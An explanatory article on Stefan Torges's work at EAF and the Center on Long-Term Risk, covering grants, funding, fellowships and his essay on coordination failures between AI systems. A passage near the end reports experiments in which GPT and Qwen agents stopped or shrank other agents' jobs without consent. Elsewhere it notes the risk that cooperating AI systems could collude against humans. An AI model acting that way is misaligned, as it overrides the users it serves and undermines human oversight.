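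EAF drew two main lessons. The first was that it lacked research leadership: some of its staff were good at leading and others at research, but nobody was good at both. Torges thought it would be hard to hire someone who was, and preferred to help existing staff gain the missing experience. At the end of 2019 the team still had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. The second lesson was that its researchers, many of whom were remote, should work in the same place. This supported the move to London. Both lessons are sensible for a small team, largely regardless of whether they explain the success of RAND or PARC.

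### Institutions for a whole community

In March 2020 Torges applied the same thinking to effective altruism as a whole in *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions*. He argued that a community that had changed its mind so much in ten years was probably still wrong about many things and should build better ways of finding out. He suggested prizes for criticism of popular assumptions, surveys of experts, peer review, joint projects between people who disagree, and a shared wiki. The AI researcher Rohin Shah liked the aim but doubted that dedicated community builders could achieve it. In his experience, most such attempts fail because they don't solve a problem that people in the field have, and each failure makes everyone less willing to try the next one. He wanted people to learn a field well, test improvements on their own work, and turn them into institutions only if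 they succeeded. Torges agreed with all of this. Another commenter warned that people who design institutions overestimate how much work others will put into them, and thought that the community's informal norms had so far been more valuable than most of its formal institutions.

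## Grants, fellowships and funding at CLR

One of the two jobs EAF advertised in 2018 was to help it make grants. That November it launched the EAF Fund, later renamed the CLR Fund, to pay for work on reducing s-risks from AI. Donors contribute to the fund, and a few managers decide by simple majority who gets the money. The first managers were Vollmer; Lukas Gloor, who was responsible for setting EAF's priorities; and Brian Tomasik, a writer who had helped found FRI.

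### The fund and its first round

*Launching the EAF Fund* lists the Effective Altruism Foundation's four priority topics: decision theory (how agents should choose), AI designs that do comparatively little harm when they fail, AI governance, and broad research on how to improve the long-term future. EAF expected to support individuals and small groups more often than large institutions. It thought no senior academic could judge how much a proposal would reduce s-risks, because there was so little academic work on them. The fund's managers would have to make that judgment themselves and consult specialists on particular points. The fund held $68,638, and EAF expected to give away between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year.

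The fund's first open application round, in 2019, produced six grants worth $221,306, and about $600,000 was left at the end of the year. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributed the low spending partly to its failure to hire a grantmaking researcher. The fund managers' notes on its *CLR Fund* page suggest that they also had trouble finding applications they really wanted to fund.

The largest grant, of $81,503, freed the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed from teaching for a year. Ahmed works on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. The managers thought highly of him but weren't sure the work would ever apply to AI safety. They gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative for research they didn't think contributed to the fund's main priorities, partly because they had so much money available. A team that wanted $75,000 to model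 races to build powerful technologies got $20,000, after one reviewer was tentatively negative about the project and another doubted the method. The managers also paid $12,147 for a model of when actions are urgent, although they thought significant new insights were unlikely.

At the end of 2020, CLR wrote that it had "found general application rounds not to be very valuable so far". It planned to study particular fields first and then approach people who could work in them. It gave no detailed reasons, but its conclusion is easy to understand given the first round. When few people work on a subject, an open call will mostly attract people who work on related subjects.

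The alternative was to fund people the managers already knew. Recipients in 2019 and 2020 included three former employees, and in two of those cases, two of the three managers had worked with the applicant. The managers disclosed this, said they had considered the conflict of interest, and argued that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective for them to make. Knowing applicants well makes them easier to judge, but people also tend to overrate colleagues they like. The fund's rules bar grants to CLR, but not to people who have worked there.

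Torges replaced Vollmer as a fund manager in 2021, and his name first appears on grants paid on 22 July that year. He kept the role after leaving CLR's staff and was still a manager in March 2026. By then the fund had made 46 grants, and Torges had helped decide 33 of them, including two where he took part only in renewals.

The biggest of these grants was larger than the whole first round: in October 2021 the fund gave $251,060 to the University of Michigan, where the computer scientist Michael Wellman wanted to develop better methods for designing and testing AI agents that bargain. The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was "a bet worth taking". Most other grants went to individuals, for degrees, short research projects or time to think about their careers. One recipient got $7,000 for a college consultant in 2021 and became CLR's Community Manager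 two years later.

The fund has since become much less active. It made ten grants in 2024 but only three from January 2025 through March 2026, worth $1,300, $5,000 and £1,200.

### Advising a funder that also paid for CLR

CLR staff had a chance to influence much larger sums through the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Ruairi Donnelly, Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in 2019. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures. The EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures* puts its assets at around $200 million in July 2022, whereas the CLR Fund held $576,879 in November 2020.

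Some CLR staff were already advising CERR by the end of 2020, and they began recommending grants in 2021. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the organisation listed three decisions that CERR had based partly on this advice:

- CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation.
- It gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.
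- It invested in Anthropic, then a newly announced AI company. CLR did not report the amount, but the wiki entry EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* records that the funder took part in the company's Series A and Series B investment rounds.

"Partly" could mean anything from a decisive recommendation to a second opinion, so it is hard to tell how much credit CLR deserves for any of them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research that helps advanced AI systems cooperate for the benefit of all humanity, a much broader aim than reducing s-risks. It has no formal tie to CLR, but three CLR employees formed a team to set it up, and Lewis Hammond, one of CLR's 2021 summer fellows, joined them. The foundation planned to use its endowment for grants, scholarships, workshops and seminars.

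CLR called itself "ambivalent" about its first year of advising. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had failed to investigate causes and interventions systematically, and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network. The CLR Fund had much the same limitation, but the advising involved far more money.

CLR also had a conflict of interest, because its staff were advising an organisation that funded it. In 2020 CERR promised to contribute roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. Its grants to CLR totalled around $1.24 million by the time of the 2021 review, about two-thirds of CLR's budget for that year. CLR warned that it might face serious difficulties without CERR's continued support. Donnelly, one of CERR's founders, chaired CLR's board. Althaus sat on the board until December 2021, when Vollmer, another founder,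 took the seat.

From May 2021 Torges worked for both CLR and CERR, now Macroscopic Ventures. Forethought, his current employer, describes him as a former Managing Director of Macroscopic who oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants. CERR's $15 million grant to the Cooperative AI Foundation became public on 4 May 2021, so CERR had probably decided on it before he joined.

None of this shows that anyone misused a position. Few people knew much about s-risks, so a funder that cared about the subject would naturally ask CLR. CLR also disclosed both the advice and the money in its annual reviews, and it kept the CLR Fund independent of CERR. But it didn't explain in those reviews who stepped aside when CERR decided how much to give CLR. It also didn't describe any check on its less direct interest in the two Cooperative AI grants, which built up a field it worked in. CLR's researchers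 presumably recommended that field because they believed in it. An adviser with no stake in the field might still have compared it with more alternatives, which CLR admitted it had not done systematically.

The funder has since grown. It gave about $30 million in 2025 and, according to its Idealist profile, *Macroscopic Ventures*, now makes up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. CLR still listed it as one of its funders in October 2026.

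### Fellowships and seminars

Torges also launched CLR's summer research fellowship, according to Forethought. The first one, in 2020, lasted three months. CLR received 67 applications and made 11 offers. Everyone accepted, but two people postponed until 2021, so nine took part. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* credits the programme with at least four hires and two grants.

The fellowship served as a long job trial for CLR. EAF had tested finalists for a week in its 2018 hiring round, while the fellowship let CLR watch people do research for a summer. CLR had fourteen fellows in 2021, in two groups of seven, and three of them took permanent jobs there. Tristan Cook, who now manages the organisation, was in that year's programme.

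In early 2021 CLR also ran two introductory seminars on s-risks, with about fifteen participants each. It hoped the seminars would teach newcomers the basics without a separate call for each person. Asked how likely they were to recommend the seminar to a friend or colleague who shared their values, participants gave average scores of 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. Summer fellows gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 for recommending their programme to a friend, and everyone who answered the survey gave the top score for being glad they had taken part.

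Such scores are encouraging for the organisers but weak evidence of impact. The respondents chose both to attend and to answer, and some may have wanted a job or a grant from CLR. When nearly everyone gives the top mark, the survey also can't distinguish a good programme from an excellent one. In 2022 CLR asked participants in its introductory programme to compare it with an ideal one, and the average fell to 7.7 out of 10. A retreat that October had 33 participants, and those who answered the survey rated it 8.1 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, which is difficult for anyone to estimate.

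Former CLR fellows moved to organisations such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and Rethink Priorities, a research group. Michael Aird, a 2020 fellow, joined Rethink Priorities and drew on CLR's programme when he helped design a fellowship there. But able people interested in AI risk might have found such jobs anyway, and CLR acknowledged that it had not systematically assessed how much difference it made to fellows' careers.

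Nine fellows took part in 2022 and ten in 2023. Clifton reported that community building progressed slowly in 2023 because the staff responsible had left and uncertain funding delayed hiring a replacement. By the end of that year, CLR had hired a new Community Manager and was asking donors for money to run a larger fellowship in 2024.

### The budget and the 2022 shortfall

CLR's budget rose from $994,000 in 2020 to $1.83 million in 2021, for 13.7 full-time positions. The cost per position stayed at about $134,000, so the growth came from a larger team. For 2022, CLR planned to spend 236,000 Swiss francs a month, or about $3.1 million over the year, and it began the year with the equivalent of about fourteen full-time staff. Unless it expected to hire many more people, its cost per person had also risen.

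CLR's reserves fell from 15 months of expenses in November 2019 to about six and a half months a year later. They recovered to 8.8 months in December 2021, but most of that money had not arrived yet. About 1.2 million francs was due from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk, and 270,000 from CERR. Without those payments, CLR had 602,000 francs, enough for about two and a half months, so it depended heavily on a few funders keeping to their plans.

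The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was short of money at the end of 2022. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, the charity said it had cut its original 2023 budget by 30%. Staff took voluntary pay cuts. With these and other savings, CLR had enough money for six months.

CLR set three fundraising goals. The minimum, $750,000, would pay for another three months, which implies that it was still spending about $250,000 a month after the cuts. With $2.17 million it could operate for twelve months and reverse some of the cuts, and with $3.18 million it could operate for fifteen and hire a few more people. A reader asked whether a donation would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. CLR replied that it might have to shrink, but that short-term insolvency was very unlikely.

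CLR blamed the shortfall on unspecified "recent events", probably the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that November. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major backer of effective altruism, and Fortune (2022) reported that the board of the FTX Future Fund had resigned and left the status of all its grants unclear. The fund's chief executive was Beckstead, who had worked out the communication guidelines with EAF. CLR did not say whether it had expected money from the fund.

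CLR's main supporter had a more direct connection to FTX. Donnelly had been the exchange's chief of staff, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on FTX digital tokens that the exchange sent to a charity at Donnelly's request. In 2019 Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of salary into the tokens at 5 cents each, weeks before they went on public sale at $1. The charity, which became Polaris Ventures, made millions of dollars by selling them. After FTX collapsed, the charity was trying to recover money from a frozen account on the exchange. Mintz, the law firm representing Donnelly, says the tokens were unpaid wages and never belonged to FTX, and that nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct.

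A funder with money stuck at FTX might have become more cautious about supporting CLR, and other donors may have lost money too. This would fit the timing, but it is a guess. The size of the frozen account matters a lot, since Polaris had reported assets of around $200 million a few months earlier.

Clifton's review of 2023 doesn't include the total that the appeal raised. CLR stayed open that year on what it calls a significantly smaller budget than in 2022. Three employees left and two joined, and at the end of the year CLR was still $770,000 short of its target budget for 2024.

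## Why AI developers might need to coordinate to prevent conflict between their systems

Torges first wrote about AI policy in 2019, while he was at the Effective Altruism Foundation. In July he listed ways European governments might shape AI. They could regulate DeepMind, a leading AI company in Britain, make rules that global companies would find easier to follow everywhere than only in Europe, or use their influence in international bodies. He thought the best reason to work on this in Europe was personal fit, since many US government jobs exclude foreigners. In November he compared AI research in the US, China and Europe by counting papers and patents. The US led on almost every measure, and Europe and China were often close together, though he didn't find the underlying studies very reliable. He planned a second part on what each region put into its research, but his forum page doesn't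 list one.

### Why capable, aligned systems might still fight

In his March 2021 essay *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argued that AI systems built by different developers might end up in a destructive conflict that none of them wanted. He focused on multipolar scenarios, in which several powerful AI systems interact. Such a conflict would be a bargaining failure, an outcome that leaves every party much worse off than an agreement they could have reached. Torges thought the worst cases could lead to human extinction or something even worse.

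Torges argued that alignment would not be enough to prevent conflict between AI systems. An aligned system does what its developers want, or at least tries to. But in the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, and they still came close to causing one. Torges thought that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to reach a deal. The analogy gives this claim only limited support, since the real Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach one. His main reason comes from game theory, which describes two problems that bargaining skill doesn't remove.

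The mixed-motive coordination problem arises when two agents must settle on the same Pareto-optimal outcome but prefer different ones. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.) The standard example is a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Anna and Ben want to go to a concert together, but Anna prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky. The payoffs below, with Anna's listed first, are illustrative and don't come from Torges.

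| | Ben goes to Bach | Ben goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Anna goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium, meaning neither friend would gain by changing plans alone. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Anna goes to Bach with probability 2/3, which makes Ben indifferent because he expects 2/3 × 1 from Bach and 1/3 × 2 from Stravinsky. Ben goes to Stravinsky with probability 2/3 for the same reason. They meet at each concert with probability 2/9, so they meet only 4/9 of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. Either would do better by meeting at the concert they like less, which pays them 1.

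Even this calculation assumes that Anna and Ben correctly predict each other's choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post arguing that this is a poor assumption for AI bargaining. If each is confident that the other will give way, both insist and get nothing.

Anna and Ben could toss a coin, which seems fair because their positions mirror each other. Often there is no obvious solution. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), the companion experiment to Torges's essay, changed the payoffs to 4 and 1 for Bach and 2 and 2 for Stravinsky. Bach then gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives more to whoever does worst. A coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another standard test of a fair deal. Two AI systems that each follow a sensible rule could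 therefore choose different concerts.

Simple learning agents trained on four small games and were then paired either with agents they had trained with or with agents trained separately. When a game had one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually found it. In the two games with several competing fair outcomes, they did somewhat worse even when they followed the same fairness rule, and much worse when they followed different rules. In one game, some agents treated another agent's fairness rule as cheating and punished it.

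The prior selection problem concerns the beliefs each side brings to a negotiation. Each side usually knows things that the other doesn't, such as how much it would lose in a war. The standard game-theoretic solution requires both sides to know each other's priors, the probabilities they assign to such hidden facts before they learn more. Torges worried that two AI systems could start with different priors, so that one considers its own threat credible while the other considers it a bluff. No rule of rationality determines a single correct set of priors. A trained system's priors could depend on the random numbers used to start its training, or on which other agents it happened to encounter.

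Separate development makes both problems worse. Systems usually earn lower rewards when they fail to reach agreement during training, so they learn to deal with their training partners, but a rival company's system may behave quite differently. Torges compared this to people growing up in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A 2005 study by Henrich and colleagues found average offers of 42–48% among Western students and 25–57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies also find that people cooperate less when playing against members of other cultures, but Torges gave this little weight because distrust of strangers could explain it.

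Torges gave two reasons not to leave the prevention of conflict to the AI systems themselves, even though they may be much cleverer than their developers. First, training may already have fixed their priors or their ideas of fairness. Second, if they are still free to choose a common rule, each possible rule will favour one of them, so they will have to bargain over which to adopt. He called this "incompatibility problems all the way down".

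Torges thought two reasonable agents might work out a rule that both could accept, but he saw no guarantee that training would produce agents that reason this way. His argument shows that intelligence alone can't guarantee agreement, but it gives little indication of how often agents would fail to agree. People with different ideas of fairness regularly settle disputes without first agreeing on a theory of fairness.

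Stastny and colleagues tested a simple version of reasonableness by building agents that could switch to another fairness rule when they noticed their partner following it. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable rule in common. However, an agent that accepts only one rule can exploit a partner that accepts two, because the partner will switch to the first agent's preferred rule. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which real AI systems often wouldn't.

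Another objection is that two AI systems could fight a limited war and then return to negotiations. Torges imagined one system making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory. The other might refuse, even knowing that war would follow, because it had committed to rejecting unfair offers so that nobody could exploit it. He replied that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule out a second round of talks, and that private information makes failure more likely. His reply is convincing for the worst conflicts, but if the first clashes are small, the systems and their developers would have a chance to learn from them.

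### Why developers might find it easier to agree

Developers might be better than their AI systems at avoiding conflict because they know less about what they are bargaining over. Torges expected them to be unsure of their own values and of how any particular arrangement would affect them, but quite sure that they wanted to avoid a catastrophe.

In the concert game, suppose Anna and Ben have to choose before they know which concert each will prefer. If each thinks both concerts are equally likely to be the one worth 2, each concert has an expected value of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for both of them. They still have to pick the same one, but neither has a reason to object to the other's suggestion, so a short conversation should be enough for them to agree.

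This argument still works if the developers know a little about which outcome suits them, but not if they know a lot. If Anna is 60% sure that Bach is her better concert, it is worth 1.6 to her and Stravinsky 1.4. She loses only 0.2 by giving way, but at least 1.4 if they fail to meet. At 90%, the concerts are worth 1.9 and 1.1, so her loss from giving way rises to 0.8, and she has much more reason to hold out. At 100%, they are back in the original game.

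AI developers probably know little about how a technical choice in training would affect negotiations years later. They would know much more about their share in a joint company, or about which of them is ahead. Torges expected agreement to be harder for the developers' successors, including humans who use AI to look further ahead, so agreement may also become harder for developers as they rely more on AI for planning.

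He gave two other reasons. Most people are more anxious to avoid a disaster than to secure the largest possible gain. And, as the political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989, negotiators who don't know what the best deal would look like tend to explore options together and accept something workable. They may miss some gains, but they are less likely to get stuck in a long stalemate.

Whether developers succeed also depends on when they choose. If Anna buys her ticket first and tells Ben, he will join her, because going to Stravinsky alone gives him nothing. If they choose at the same time, the outcome is uncertain unless one can credibly commit first. If they play repeatedly, an agreement should last once they reach it, since breaking it hurts both. Before they agree, each has a reason to hold out. Refusing the worse concert lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round but raises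 it by 1 in every later round if the other gives in.

Torges compares a close race between AI companies to a simultaneous game, because each company fixes its design before seeing the other's. Releasing one version after another resembles a repeated game. Agreement seems nearly certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer might not need an agreement.

### Compatible systems or one joint system

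Developers who want to prevent conflict could build separate systems that are compatible, or build one system together. Torges didn't think they could directly set the priors and fairness rules of a system trained by machine learning, since these might exist only implicitly in its behaviour. They could instead agree on how to train the systems, for example on the rewards, the situations the systems practise in, or the instructions for people who rate the systems' behaviour. To build a joint system, developers could do anything from sharing an engineering project to merging fully.

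Torges preferred the joint system for altruistic reasons. If every developer took part, no separate systems would be left to bargain with each other. The agreement would also be harder to back out of, and the developers would no longer be racing.

Torges acknowledged that joint projects have problems of their own. The partners would have to settle what the system should do when they disagree, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development in general. He still tended to think such an agreement would be good, especially in a close race, but he left its side effects for later work. That is a serious gap in the case for a joint system, because a project without rivals would have a great deal of power, and he says little in the essay about who would control it.

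He expected developers to lean towards compatible systems rather than a joint one, because compatible systems probably have lower transaction costs, the costs of making and keeping an agreement. Under either approach, finding partners would take little effort, and negotiations could be difficult. But two companies that merge their teams need a new administration, whereas an agreement on compatible features should largely enforce itself. Transaction costs also rise faster for a joint system as more developers join.

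Torges knew of no competitors that had merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. They normally agree on a standard instead. The countries behind CERN, Concorde and the International Space Station worked together mainly to share costs or expertise. He was more optimistic about a joint AI system if there were only a few private developers and they cared about the astronomical stakes.

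An agreement on compatible features would enforce itself if a developer could only lose by departing from it. But if one system will accept several fairness rules, a rival developer can gain by secretly training its own system to accept only the one that favours it most. Stastny and colleagues found this kind of exploitation, so developers might need to inspect each other's systems.

Most of Torges's proposals would make an agreement easier to reach. Researchers could build tests that show developers how separately trained systems fail to cooperate, and could look for obvious compromises that both sides might accept. Standards bodies could provide a place to negotiate and let developers trade concessions on several issues at once. For joint projects, he pointed to the "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter, which he thought the company had added to prevent a development race.

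Developers might also end up with compatible systems without understanding the problem. They could adjust their systems after early versions interacted badly, or all buy the same bargaining software from another company. Torges suggested tournaments between different companies' systems, which would reveal failures before deployment. Regulators could also require developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt their systems to the first developer's, but this could encourage a race to be first.

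### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can now test some of this with AI agents that carry out tasks for people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings where people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Teams did worse than the single agent in every setting.

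With a shared computing budget, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result on Claude Opus 5 and 32% on Claude Sonnet 5. Teams whose members could message each other achieved 30% and 12%. In another setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and one user made a specific request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams.

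The teams mostly failed for reasons other than the ones Torges gave, so these results give little support to his preference for a joint system. Each team ran on one model, so separate development can't explain why its members failed to coordinate. In large teams sharing a budget, many agents never acted. The assistants often completed an order before reading the messages about it. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had it in view only 47–67% of the time.

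Shared instructions often closed the gap between teams and single agents. In one setting, four agents competed to get software changes approved before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, and a single agent achieved just over 90%. When every agent knew which changes had priority and a team lead dropped the last one, teams reached 97%. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. These results are encouraging for compatible systems, but the experimenters could impose a rule. Competing developers would first have to agree on one, which is the hard part of Torges's problem.

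One finding does fit his premise that systems from different developers will treat each other differently. When sharing a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Mixed teams might therefore clash, or the more aggressive agents might take advantage of the others, but Paliskara and colleagues report no results for mixed teams.

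Torges also suggested that systems might be compatible simply because developers build them in similar ways. Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice, but it can be a disadvantage when they need to divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of nine agents could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose one resource and at least two chose the other. Agents in a group received either the same arbitrary number or different ones. For one model, the overall share of agents choosing each resource hardly changed, but different numbers produced a better mix within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished all their jobs. Agents with the same number probably made the same choice too often.

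Other recent tests include one of agents trading in a market and one of agents scheduling meetings for different people. CoopEval (2026) tests ways of sustaining cooperation when individual and shared interests conflict. Vincent Conitzer, whose laboratory CERR had funded, co-wrote it. All these experiments involve much lower stakes than the conflicts Torges had in mind, and none of the agents could make the irrevocable commitments he feared.

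### Making failure less costly

CLR's later work moved towards technical ways of reducing conflict. In 2022 it published three posts on when such work makes a difference, ending with *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* The work is useful only if AI systems would otherwise get into conflict and aligning them with their overseers wouldn't make it redundant. It might help even if alignment fails, by preventing a war with consequences worse than extinction. The posts also cover a possibility that Torges's games leave out, which is that an AI system might want conflict, for instance out of spite, and a compatible idea of fairness would do little to stop it.

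CLR now puts much of its effort into safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. These are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni gives two main examples in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026. Agents could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting. Or an agent could build a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about the agent's real one, so that anyone threatening the successor would target the new goal.

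Safe Pareto improvements don't require the agents to agree on what is fair, which seems to avoid the endless series of disputes Torges describes. But there may be several such improvements, and each agent may insist on a different one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied agents that can read each other's programs and found conditions under which all of them would choose the same improvement. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that each agent then gets at least as much as it would from the deal it likes least.

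In the concert game, that would give Anna and Ben at least 1 each even if both insisted on their favourite. But neither would then lose anything by insisting rather than giving way, so they might both insist more often. One solution is for Anna to promise that she will demand no more than she would have if Ben had refused the arrangement. Ben has to be able to check this, and the 2024 result assumes that he can. It also assumes that the agents commit independently, and makes assumptions about what they expect from agents that refuse to take part. CLR is trying to find out how much of the result survives without these assumptions.

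DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but people or early AI systems might rule them out by accident. Two systems might each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. A developer might also forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a protective new goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve it. CLR therefore plans to test how current models reason about such commitments and to ask AI companies to keep the option open where this is easy. This asks much less of companies than Torges's request, since they could do it without first reaching an agreement with their rivals.

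Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk because of doubt about whether work on s-risks reduces suffering on balance. That doubt is also a problem for all these proposals. Helping AI systems cooperate might prevent a war, but CLR acknowledged in its 2022 posts that it might also help them collude against humans. A joint project might prevent conflict but also bring dangerous systems sooner. If such effects can't reasonably be weighed against each other, knowing that conflict would be terrible isn't enough to decide which policy to support.

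The other members of CLR's conceptual research team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which CLR lists among its research, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues explore one response, which is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. They think this favours helping people and animals in the near term. Clifton moved part of his time to animal welfare grants.

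CLR's other staff and its board, which included Torges, did not share this conclusion. Clifton's successors accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict but still thought CLR should continue. The doubt may help explain the appeal of safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni values partly because they are less likely to backfire. They can reduce the harm from a conflict without making either side demand or concede more, but DiGiovanni warns that efforts to keep them available could have large, harmful side effects.
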